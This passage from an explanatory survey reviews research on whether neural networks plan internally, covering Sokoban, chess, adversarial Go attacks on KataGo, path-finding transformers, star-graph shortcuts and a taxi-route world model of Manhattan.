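| The player | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network also plays better with extra time to compute. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, held the player still at the start of each level while the network kept running. Six of these thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, and the plans that probes could read became longer and more accurate. On levels that it solved only with the extra steps, the network pushed the first box onto its target about four steps too early when it ran without them.

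Sometimes the network gains time by walking the player in a circle, even though every step carries a small penalty. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75 per cent of the early circles. A network that reacted to each board with fixed rules and kept nothing between steps would not benefit from seeing the same board again.

The researchers found no sign that the network assigns a value to each complete plan. They concluded with low confidence that, although it improves its plan, it does not generate several plans and pick the best. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same type of network, describes in more detail how it builds a route.

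The network stores the plan in a set of channels, each with one value per square. High activity at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend a route by a square or so at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, and the same kernels spread these back along the route until it disappears and an alternative can take over. When two routes leave the same square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections through which the routes compete, both stayed active. The network therefore chooses between routes through competition on individual squares, not by scoring whole plans.

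The researchers also erased what the 59 plan channels had stored from the previous step, and the success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. When they did the same to the other 37 channels, which mostly hold short-term information, it fell by 10.5 per cent.

Each kernel is as local as the heuristics in Othello-GPT, but the network applies it to every square. Repeating a few such rules can produce a long plan, so the method looks more like a compact procedure than a bag of separate rules. The architecture makes this easier because the network must use the same weights everywhere, whereas Othello-GPT had to learn its rule for A4 separately.

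The procedure also works, within limits, on boards larger than those used in training. The network trained on ten-by-ten boards, but the researchers got it to solve a forty-by-forty level by making the kernels that extend routes 1.4 times stronger. In the earlier study, with a modified output stage but no such boost, it solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide and failed on all wider ones, which shows a limit on how far a plan can extend.

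### Strong chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to imitate the chess engine Stockfish. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion examples. To play, the transformer estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate.

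The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs its rating was 2299. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, nearly as many as AlphaZero with tree search (95.6 per cent). Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so memorisation can't explain the result.

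"Without search" means that the program around Ruoss and colleagues' transformer does not search. They did not study what happens inside the transformer, so their result does not show that pattern recognition is enough for strong chess. Jenner and colleagues point out that the transformer is similar to Leela in design and strength, so it may look ahead too.

Ruoss and colleagues tested smaller networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. Networks with 2 and 4 layers solved 54.7 and 40.5 per cent of puzzles, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 per cent. This could be a sign of look-ahead, which would need several layers to compute a line of moves, but recognising a complicated pattern may also need several layers. The four-layer network also did worse than the two-layer one, so depth alone can't explain the results.

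In a completely winning position, the transformer may switch between different ways of winning and never finish the game. This apparent planning failure comes largely from its training data, in which every forced checkmate had a value of 100 per cent, whether it took three moves or five. The transformer also makes occasional tactical mistakes, but Leela's abandoned solutions show that such mistakes can occur even when look-ahead works.

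Editing the board and watching only the chosen move doesn't show whether a network looks ahead or recognises patterns. In one position from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a network pushes a pawn to trap a white rook on b3. If the researchers remove White's pawn from b2, the network no longer chooses this move. It might have computed that the rook could escape, or it might have learned that the trap requires a pawn on b2.

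### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, players place stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until just before the capture.

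The attacker otherwise plays badly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo combines a network with tree search, so the program does look ahead despite this failure. The attacker won all 1,000 games when KataGo used no search, and 97.3 per cent when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits to possible positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. At 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. More search helps, but the search relies on the network to suggest moves and evaluate the resulting positions. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search may spend little time on the moves that capture it.

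The games without search also don't show whether KataGo's network looks ahead internally, because it could compute several future moves and still misjudge the ring in the resulting position.

Attempts to repair the weakness are more informative about how the network judges groups. KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with rings. This stopped the original attacker, but after Wang and colleagues trained that attacker further, it won 47 per cent of games against an updated KataGo with 4,096 visits.

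*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. A new attacker still won 56 per cent of games against KataGo's strongest network from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. For the second, the researchers alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo usually beat the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the defender, won 81 per cent of games when the defender used 512 visits per move.

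The third defence replaced the usual convolutional network with a transformer, but the transformer lost to ring attacks too. This counts against the explanation that convolutional networks lose because they build up their view of the board from small patches and so might miss a shape as large as a ring.

The new attackers in the second defence still used rings, but varied their size, position and the stones inside. Tseng and colleagues note that people find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but the trained networks did not generalise smoothly from one to another. Local rules would explain this, because each round of training could add rules for the latest shapes and leave others uncovered. A compact procedure for deciding whether a group is safe should have transferred better once training had corrected it. But nobody has traced how KataGo's network makes that decision,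 so the evidence for local rules here comes only from its failures.

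## Do maze-solving and path-finding transformers search or use shortcuts?

Mazes raise the same question as chess and Sokoban, because a turn can look promising and still lead to a dead end. The Sokoban network takes a board as input, but the transformers in this section take the maze as text. The text lists pairs of connected squares, such as "(1,2) to (1,3)", in random order, followed by a start and a target. The transformer must output the path, one square per token. The same format works for any graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges).

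To search internally, a network would have to store the graph and explore it, either outwards from the start by extending a frontier of reachable nodes, or backwards from the target. It would also have to record its progress so that each layer could continue where the previous one stopped. Shortcuts can produce many of the same paths. For example, a network could always step towards the target, follow corridors while guessing at forks, or reproduce path shapes common in training.

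### A maze stored inside the network

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, used linear probes to recover over 90 per cent of a maze's walls from the activations at the single token that marks the start of the path. On six-by-six mazes, 99.2 per cent of the best model's paths ended at the target, but only 82.4 per cent were correct throughout. On seven-by-seven mazes, which were unlike most of its training mazes, 98.4 per cent still ended at the target, but about 70 per cent broke the rules on the way, for instance by passing through a wall.

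Some of the other models did well even though no linear probe could decode a maze from them. The researchers also didn't test whether changing the stored maze would change the path.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) ran that test on two better models, Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes. Both have six layers and about 19 million parameters, and they differ mainly in how they encode the positions of tokens. Their training mazes had no loops, so only one route connected any two squares.

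A semicolon follows each connection in the input. Three of the eight attention heads in Stan's first layer, and all four in Terry's, attend from the semicolon to the two squares just before it and copy them to the semicolon's position. Stan's three heads divide the squares like the colours of a chessboard, with one head mostly handling the "black" squares and the other two mostly handling the "white" ones.

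The researchers then looked for the stored connections without assuming what form they would take. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They then used decision trees to match features to connections. Terry has one feature for each connection. Stan combines a feature specific to the connection with one that all connections share, which may explain why earlier attempts to edit such models with linear probes failed. Overwriting the output of the heads changed the matching features, so the two approaches had found the same representation of the maze.

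To add a connection, Spies and colleagues switched on its feature at every semicolon and checked whether the model took the path the new connection would allow. To remove one, they gave the model a maze with an extra connection and set that connection's feature to zero. They tried about 200 mazes for each connection, and adding worked more often than removing. In Stan, additions worked in 35 per cent of cases and removals never did.

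But Stan's failures are poor evidence of an asymmetry. The removal test used inputs with more connections than Stan was trained on, and Stan can't solve mazes that long even without an intervention. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on signs that a connection exists than on the lack of such signs, but only Terry's results are relevant here, and one model is limited evidence. Stan's results from adding connections are more interesting. Stan could sometimes use an extra connection that the researchers had activated internally, even though it failed when the input listed the same number of connections. It seems to have trouble reading a long list of connections rather than using a map that contains more of them.

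These maps are causal world models in the sense defined earlier, but they do not show that the model searches the maze. A network that simply steps towards the target whenever the way is open also has to represent which ways are open, and it would use a new opening too. To find out whether a network searches, researchers have to trace how it gets from the map to the path.

### Backwards from the goal

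Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, did this for trees, which are graphs whose branches spread from one node, the root, and never rejoin. Their transformer has six layers with one attention head each. They trained it on 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes to write the path from the root to a given leaf (a node at the end of a branch). It solved 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

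The model may have to choose between branches when it goes forwards in a tree, but not when it goes backwards, because only one edge leads into each node. A tree with seven nodes shows how the model uses this. From the root A, one branch runs through B and D to F, and the other runs through C and E to G. The goal is G, so the model's first step should be C.

| Layer | What the model does | Chain so far |
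|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joins the two ends of each edge in the list, and copies the goal to the last token | G |
| 2 | Finds the edge that leads into G and copies its other end | E, G |
| 3 | Does the same for E | C, E, G |
| 4 | Does the same for C and reaches the root | A, C, E, G |

Each layer after the first climbs one edge, so a model with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges. This path has three edges and needs four layers. A three-layer model would reach C and could output it as the last node found, but if the goal were E, that rule would wrongly output A. A two-layer model reaches only E, which isn't enough to determine whether E is on B's arm or C's, so its output would be a guess.

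Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by running the model on two trees that had the same node at a given height above the goal. They replaced one head's output on the first tree with its output on the second. If the head copies that node, the swap should not hurt performance. The model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

The model has two other methods for longer paths. It uses the positions of tokens the task doesn't need, such as commas, to climb from other nodes at the same time. It then joins the resulting pieces of path where they overlap. Overwriting those positions after layer 4 had no effect on paths of up to four edges but a large effect on paths of more than five.

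The last resort is a heuristic in the final two layers, which raise the scores of the current node's children and lower the scores of leaves. This favours children that lead to other nodes. If B were a dead end in the seven-node tree, the heuristic would point the two-layer model to C. But B and C each lead to another node, so the heuristic favours neither.

A single network contains both a compact procedure, which works for any node labels, and a rule of thumb for cases the procedure can't handle. High accuracy on 16-node trees hides the switch between the two. The detailed analysis covers only inputs that list edges from the leaves up to the root, although early checks suggested that the model handles other orders in much the same way.

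### Reachable sets that grow at each layer

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found that transformers trained on graphs where branches can rejoin use a faster method than climbing one edge per layer. Each node's token stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. At each layer, the token adds the set stored for a node at the edge of its own set, so the distance the set covers can double.

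In the seven-node tree, C's set contains E after the first layer, and E's set contains G. The second layer merges these two sets, so C's set now contains G, while B's set contains only nodes from its own arm. A third layer can pick C. Doubling saves only one layer over climbing here, but over a distance of 16 edges, perfect doubling takes five layers and climbing takes 17.

Saparov and colleagues looked for this method on 2,000 inputs. For each input, they changed attention weights one at a time, kept those that affected the answer, and traced which nodes' information each weight carried. The method appeared in nearly all examples for the trained models but not in an untrained one. Many merges used smaller sets than were available, because the models had more layers than they needed and gained nothing from merging efficiently. This helps explain why a model trained on problems that required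 up to 12 steps of look-ahead could handle 13 or 14 steps but no more.

What the models learned depended heavily on their training graphs. Random graphs rarely require more than one or two steps of look-ahead, and a model trained on them was unreliable even when a problem required only five. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a balanced training set in which every amount of look-ahead was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't help. A model trained on this set was almost perfect on all three kinds of graph in the study.

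Even with the balanced set, the share of eight-layer models that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew, with 14 random starting points tried for each graph size. Larger models reached a partial solution sooner, but the amount of training they needed to find the full solution showed no clear relation to their size.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, offer one explanation of how large graphs can lead training astray. Their task is to say which nodes have a path between them. The input is a table A, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and along the diagonal. An entry of the power Aᵏ is above zero exactly when the two nodes are within k steps. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analyse, one layer can multiply three copies of its input:

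A × A × A = A³

A second layer can then multiply three copies of A³ to get A⁹, so L layers cover distances of up to 3ᴸ. The paper proves that this limit is exact if the weights are not negative. In experiments, two-layer models were reliable only up to nine steps.

The network can also learn a shortcut and predict a path between any two nodes that both have many edges. This is usually right on random graphs. It fails when a graph consists of two separate groups, each with every node linked to every other, because all the nodes have many edges but no path connects the groups.

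Training on graphs within the limit weakens the shortcut and strengthens the multiplication. If many of the graphs contain longer paths, which the multiplication can't find, training strengthens the shortcut instead. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on random graphs of 20 nodes was nearly perfect on similar graphs but almost always wrong on two separate chains of ten nodes. After Ye and colleagues removed the training graphs with distances above nine, the same kind of transformer solved the chains. Training graphs can also be too easy. A one-layer model trained only on distances up to two failed at three, which was within its limit.

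This result doesn't explain the difficulty that Saparov and colleagues found, because their models had more layers than the task required. Nobody has established why training fails in their experiments.

Some networks may use neither method. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths on graphs of up to ten nodes. The models gave each edge a position in a space that reflects how the whole graph connects. From this the researchers derived an approximate method that always picks the step that looks best in that space. Always stepping towards the target works poorly in a maze if distance is measured in a straight line, but it works well if the network has first calculated distances that take the walls into account. Most of the computation then goes into calculating those distances.

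### The star-graph shortcut

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives the clearest case of a shortcut preventing search. It uses star graphs, in which several arms of equal length extend from a central start node and the goal is at the end of one arm. The seven-node tree above is a star graph with two arms.

During training, a language model usually sees the correct answer up to the token it must predict. In the seven-node example, the model learns to predict E after seeing A and C. It can do this by finding the edge from C to E, without using the goal. It can predict G the same way. Only the first step, from A to C, requires look-ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language.

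They trained GPT-style transformers of two sizes, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 star graphs, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. All the models scored about 1/d, where d is the number of arms, the same as choosing an arm at random. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

They argue that the cheat uses up most of the training signal. Predicting the later nodes could have taught the model to trace the path back from the goal, but once the model can predict them with the cheat, it learns nothing more from them. It then has to learn the entire backward chain from the first step alone. If the chain has four links and there are ten candidate operations for each, only one of 10,000 combinations gives the right answer, and a nearly right combination does no better than a completely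 wrong one. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) found that, as predicted, the model quickly learned every node on the path except the first step. Accuracy on the first step stayed at chance for new graphs and rose for training graphs, which the model was memorising.

The results of two changes to training support the explanation. When the models had to write the path from the goal back to the start, even those trained from scratch learned the task. When models were trained with blanks in place of the correct earlier steps, some learned the easier star graphs, learning the nodes nearest the goal first. Ordinary training therefore fails to find a solution that the architecture can carry out.

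This failure doesn't extend to all path-finding tasks. In the trees that Brinkmann and colleagues used, the path can branch after the first step, so the cheat doesn't always work, and ordinary next-token training succeeded. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases directly. Next-token training stayed at 50 per cent accuracy on star graphs with two arms, however much data it had, but improved with more data and larger models on binary trees that branch at every step.

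Saparov and colleagues also trained a model on star graphs, but only to predict the next node. Because the model had no later nodes to predict, it could not use a shortcut to predict them, and it did reasonably well even on their balanced graphs. It also had hundreds of millions of training examples. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) likewise reports that training on the fixed set of 200,000 graphs is harder than training on new graphs in every batch.

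Most later fixes make the model look further ahead during training. Huang and colleagues trained it to predict two tokens at a time, and accuracy on the two-armed star rose from 50 to 100 per cent with 500,000 examples. They proved that, in a simplified two-layer version, the second prediction trains the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer then only needs to find the edge that leads into the goal, which is a short form of backward chaining. They saw similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer.

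Predicting more tokens isn't always enough. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that models trained to predict two or four tokens still failed on graphs with five arms of length five. The only model with perfect accuracy also learned to rank tokens by how soon they would appear. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) changes the training data rather than the training method, inserting a later part of the path before the first step as a subgoal.

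### Writing the search down

A model that can write out intermediate steps doesn't have to fit the whole search into its layers. Depth-first search, for example, follows one branch until it hits a dead end, then backs up and tries another. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that two layers are enough to carry it out if the model writes down each node it visits. Extra layers let the model check further ahead before it commits to a branch. With k layers, where k is at least 3, the model can look ahead

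1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

steps, which is 3 steps with four layers and 9 with six. They also proved that training on suitable examples can teach a two-layer transformer the procedure, and that it then works on new graphs. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result for trees, where training on depths of one and two is enough for deeper ones.

Saparov and colleagues trained three-layer models on written depth-first search. The models learned it at every size tested, but had more difficulty as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall. Writing out the search can also create a shortcut. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) describes models that judge a position partly by the route that led there, even though only the position matters.

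Shorter records are not always better, either. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025), models learned from written examples to find the path with the lowest total weight. Only the model trained on examples about 75 per cent longer than necessary worked reliably on new graphs.

Today's large models also solve mazes in writing. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested them on pictures of mazes, and GPT-5.5 found the shortest path in 96 per cent, GPT-5.4 in 91 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 79 per cent. The models first turned the picture into a grid of text, then listed possible paths step by step, using thousands of tokens. They stopped searching when a path was too long to list within their token limit. This is a real search, but it takes place in the text, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the models can plan a route within a single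 pass through their layers.

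## Does a taxi-route model that invents streets lack a map?

The maze transformers received each maze's connections in their input. A network that learns to navigate one fixed city from routes alone isn't given the street connections, so any map it has must come from training. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on rides through Manhattan and concluded that their implicit map of the city was incoherent. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal workings of one of these networks and found an accurate street map.

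Each ride starts with a pickup intersection and a destination, followed by a list of compass directions such as N, NW and E, and a token that ends the ride. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of ride. Some followed the shortest route between pickup and drop-off points from 2014 taxi records, others used the same points but varied the route with simulated traffic, and the rest followed random routes.

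All the networks did well on the usual tests. Their most probable next move was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time, and 96 to 99 per cent of complete rides between new pairs of points were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of these pairs.

### Two routes to the same corner

A model's ability to produce legal next moves is weak evidence that it has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. The missing record leads to illegal moves only once a column is full, so a good test has to look at longer sequences of moves.

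Take a street with five corners, numbered from west to east, and a taxi that starts at corner 1:

| Route so far | Taxi is at | Is E legal next? | Is EEE legal next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEW | Corner 2 | Yes | Yes |
| EWE | Corner 2 | Yes | Yes |
| EE | Corner 3 | Yes | No |

The compression test compares routes that end in the same place, such as EEW and EWE. A network with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both. If it allows EEE after EEW but not after EWE, it is treating one place as two different places.

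The distinction test compares routes that end in different places, such as EEW and EE. One step east is legal after both, but three steps east (EEE) are legal only after EEW. A network that allows EEE after both is treating two different places as the same.

In Manhattan, the state also includes the destination, because it determines where the ride should end. To test compression, the researchers took two routes of equal length to the same intersection, with the same destination, and sampled 30 continuations from the network after one of them. The pair passed only if the network also gave every move in all 30 continuations a probability above 1 per cent after the other route.

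Distinction has two scores, recall and precision. Some continuations are valid from one place but not from another, and recall is the share of these that the network accepts only after the route to the first place. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
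| With simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-route network almost never confuses two places, but it fails half of the compression tests. It scored 100 per cent on them when Vafa and colleagues checked only the next move, so the disagreements arise later in the route.

These scores depend on the 1 per cent threshold. Lowering it to one in a million raised the random-route network's compression score to 0.99 but reduced its distinction recall to 0.11. A network that accepts nearly everything passes the compression test easily. Changes in training method can produce the same trade-off. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that compression improved while distinction precision fell slightly, although a further change to the method avoided the loss.

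The compression test is strict, but a trained transformer can pass it. The Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98.

### The rebuilt map

To see what map the networks' rides implied, Vafa and colleagues sampled rides between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and traced them on the real map. Whenever a ride took a street that doesn't exist, their program added one, choosing the street that allowed as many of the following moves as possible. The map rebuilt from the random-route network's rides had streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that would need flyovers. When the researchers instead put random errors into correct rides at the network's own error rate, the rebuilt map was much closer to the real one.

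They also forced detours by replacing some of a network's moves with the legal move it rated least likely. When they replaced 10 per cent of moves, the shortest-route network completed only 6 per cent of its rides. The random-route network still completed all of its rides, and its success rate fell to 51 per cent when they replaced 75 per cent of moves.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City", and that this made them fragile. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) described the result to the public as near-perfect directions without an accurate internal map. Using probes, the researchers had identified the taxi's current intersection from the networks' activations with 91 to 99 per cent accuracy. They claimed that a network can record where the taxi is and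 still lack a coherent map.

### Inside the random-route network

Beckmann and colleagues studied the network behind that rebuilt map, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activity over many visits and subtracted the overall average. They call the resulting direction in the residual stream the intersection's feature. On new rides, they identified the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the network's current activity. In layer 18, this worked at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

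The researchers edited these features to test whether the network uses them. Suppose the taxi is one move west of its destination and should go east. The researchers subtract the feature for its actual intersection and add the feature for the intersection one move north of the destination. If the network uses the feature as the taxi's position, it should now choose south. In 200 cases of this kind, the network chose the move that fitted the new position 93 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent without an edit and 8 per cent with the features of random intersections. In a larger test of 4,202 intersections, the edit worked more than half the time for 94 per cent of them.

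The features also encode which exits each intersection has. When Beckmann and colleagues converted an intersection's average activity directly into probabilities for the eight compass directions, they recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4 per cent of intersections.

A map has to show where each exit from a place leads, as well as which places and exits exist. The researchers inserted one intersection's feature, gave the network a move, and checked which of the 4,516 features grew most. The feature for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets, and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. They also trained eight probes, one for each direction, to predict the next intersection from the network's activity on ordinary rides. On intersections left out of the probes' training, they were right 89.2 per cent of the time. Probes trained on shuffled answers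 were right 0.03 per cent of the time.

The first of these figures may understate how many streets the network has, because the inserted feature gives it only one earlier position, while on a real ride it draws on many. In a smaller network, scores on the insertion test fell later in training even as the probes and the driving improved. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat success on this test as evidence that the network has a street, and failure as inconclusive. The probes are more dependable, but they can't show by themselves that the network uses the connections they find.

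The network keeps a running record of the taxi's position. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the positions stored at earlier tokens cut the accuracy of the position reading from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. When the last six positions were kept, accuracy was 91.7 per cent. Erasing the record of earlier moves left accuracy at 99 per cent, so the network does not recalculate the whole route from the start.

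This is a shared internal state like the one found in Othello-GPT. It is harder to say whether the network updates it by a compact procedure or by many local rules. Manhattan's streets are too irregular for any short formula, so even a perfect program would have to store thousands of separate facts about which corner leads to which.

### A compass for distant destinations

A taxi route must lead to the destination as well as use legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a plane within the network's activity, which they call the goal compass, where the angle gives the direction from the taxi to its destination with a median error of 18 degrees. When they set the angle by hand, the taxi travelled roughly in that direction for the next 12 moves, again with a median error of 18 degrees.

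With the compass removed, over 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 per cent. Removing a random plane of the same size made no difference.

The compass gives only a straight-line bearing, so following it is more like the maze shortcut of always stepping towards the target than like searching for a route. Even so, the map and compass together can produce fairly direct rides. The network's rides normally wander, as its training rides did, and the successful ones averaged 3.7 times the shortest distance on a set of mid-length trips. The researchers cut this to 1.3 times by adjusting a single direction in layer 16, although slightly fewer rides reached the destination.

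### How an accurate map can produce illegal moves

A network with such a good map should rarely invent a street. Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal moves to errors about where the taxi is on the map. The network can make these errors because it stores its intersections in superposition. Most of the variation among the 4,516 features fits into 244 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. A feature is on average only 48 degrees from its closest neighbour.

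Suppose the feature for the true position is active with strength s, and the feature for some other intersection lies at an angle θ from it. The overlap alone gives the wrong feature a reading of s cos θ, so the true position leads by

s − s cos θ = s(1 − cos θ)

The wrong intersection ranks first if noise in the network's activity overcomes this lead. The next table applies the formula to the typical strengths the researchers measured. It uses a cosine of 0.65, typical of the wrong features in harmless errors, and one of 0.08, typical of those in the worst errors.

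| Strength of true position | Lead over a similar feature | Lead over an unrelated feature | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 509 | 178 | 468 | Level used to repair weak signals |
| 360 | 126 | 331 | Harmless error |
| 244 | 85 | 224 | Error that leads to an illegal move |
| 171 | 60 | 157 | Near-total loss of position |

When the signal weakens a little, only features similar to the true one are likely to overtake it, and these usually belong to intersections with the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves, and 91 per cent of the intersections had a feature closer to their own group's average than to any other's. The network may therefore mistake one intersection for another and still choose a legal move. The correct positions stored at earlier tokens can then fix the reading. On long trips, the wrong intersection ranked first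 at 1.5 per cent of steps, and the reading was correct again within five moves about two-thirds of the time.

The signal is weakest when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions are out of distribution and make up only 0.1 per cent of positions on ordinary rides. But the test used for the rebuilt map chose pairs of intersections at random, and these were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 on ordinary rides. In that test, such positions made up 5.4 per cent of all positions and 57.4 per cent of those where a ride left the street map.

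Vafa and colleagues had classed about a fifth of these rides as invalid. Beckmann and colleagues report that 81 per cent reached the destination and 8.5 per cent included an illegal move. More than half of the failed rides therefore seem to have stopped in the wrong place or run out of moves, with no invented streets.

The illegal moves had several causes:

| Share of illegal moves | What went wrong |
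|---|---|
| 25% | A wrong but somewhat similar intersection had the strongest reading. |
| 24% | The true position was still strongest, but other active features added support for an illegal move. |
| 29% | The signal was so weak that an almost unrelated intersection had the strongest reading. |
| 16% | A signal for ending the ride was active far from the destination, and noise was unusually high. |

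Most of the rest were moves that came up by chance even though the network had given them a tiny probability. Interventions support the account. Weakening the position signal and adding noise on healthy rides produced illegal moves, and removing the noise on failing rides cut the probability of an illegal move by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the cause.

Superposition only partly explains these errors, however. It fits the first two rows of the table well, but in the third the wrong feature hardly overlaps with the true one. The failures in that row rose to 49 per cent of illegal moves when the researchers forced detours. All four rows share a weak and noisy position signal, and overlapping features make it easier for such a signal to cause an error.

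This account also fits the comparison with random errors. Vafa and colleagues' check ruled out isolated errors at random points on correct routes. It did not test whether the network was using the right map from the wrong location, in which case errors would cluster late in long rides and depend on which intersection had replaced the true one.

The grouping by legal moves appears early in training. In a smaller network, after 1,500 of 300,000 training updates, the features gave the right set of legal moves for 87 per cent of intersections, but the researchers could reliably decode the identity of only 9 per cent. At that stage the network mostly represented the kind of intersection the taxi was at, and only later which one. A later inductive-bias test by Vafa and other co-authors treats such grouping as a weakness, but here it coexists with a detailed map and limits the damage from errors.

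### What the compression test picked up

Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the network's activity at the end of both routes represented the correct shared intersection. The failures came later, in the continuations, from the same long-ride problems.

They confirmed this by holding pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changing only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.983 when the destination was one to four moves away to 0.167 when it was more than 60 moves away, even though the positions at the end of the routes were still nearly always correct. The test can also be too lenient. Very early in training, the smaller network scored 0.404 although under 2 per cent of its rides stayed on real streets, because it could make the same bad predictions after both routes.

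A low score is therefore poor evidence that a network confuses the places where two routes end, though it is still good evidence of a fault, since a driver's position matters throughout a ride.

### A partial repair

If the map is sound and the position signal is weak, strengthening the signal should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's feature in layer 11 after every move:

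| Test | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detour rides completed | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression tests passed | 52.4% | 69.1% | 35% |

The improvement in legal moves is large, but about three-quarters of the detour failures remain. The researchers also had to supply the taxi's true position at every step, which the network had failed to track. The repair therefore shows only that the network can use its map better when it is given the taxi's position.

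Longer training helped more on the detour test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* describes a network trained on the same random rides for six passes instead of one, with a residual stream less than a quarter as wide. In tests by Beckmann and colleagues, 96.7 per cent of this network's rides had no illegal moves, and it completed 77.5 per cent of detour rides. The wrong intersection had the strongest reading about a third as often as in the original network. Training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next move reduced these errors further, and the false streets on its rebuilt map were sparse and mostly local. Some of the original network's errors probably came from too little training.

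### Networks trained on sensible routes

The case for a hidden map is much weaker for the other two networks:

| Measure | Shortest routes | With simulated traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded reliably | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where editing the position usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection correctly predicted by probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
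| Error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Detour rides completed | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

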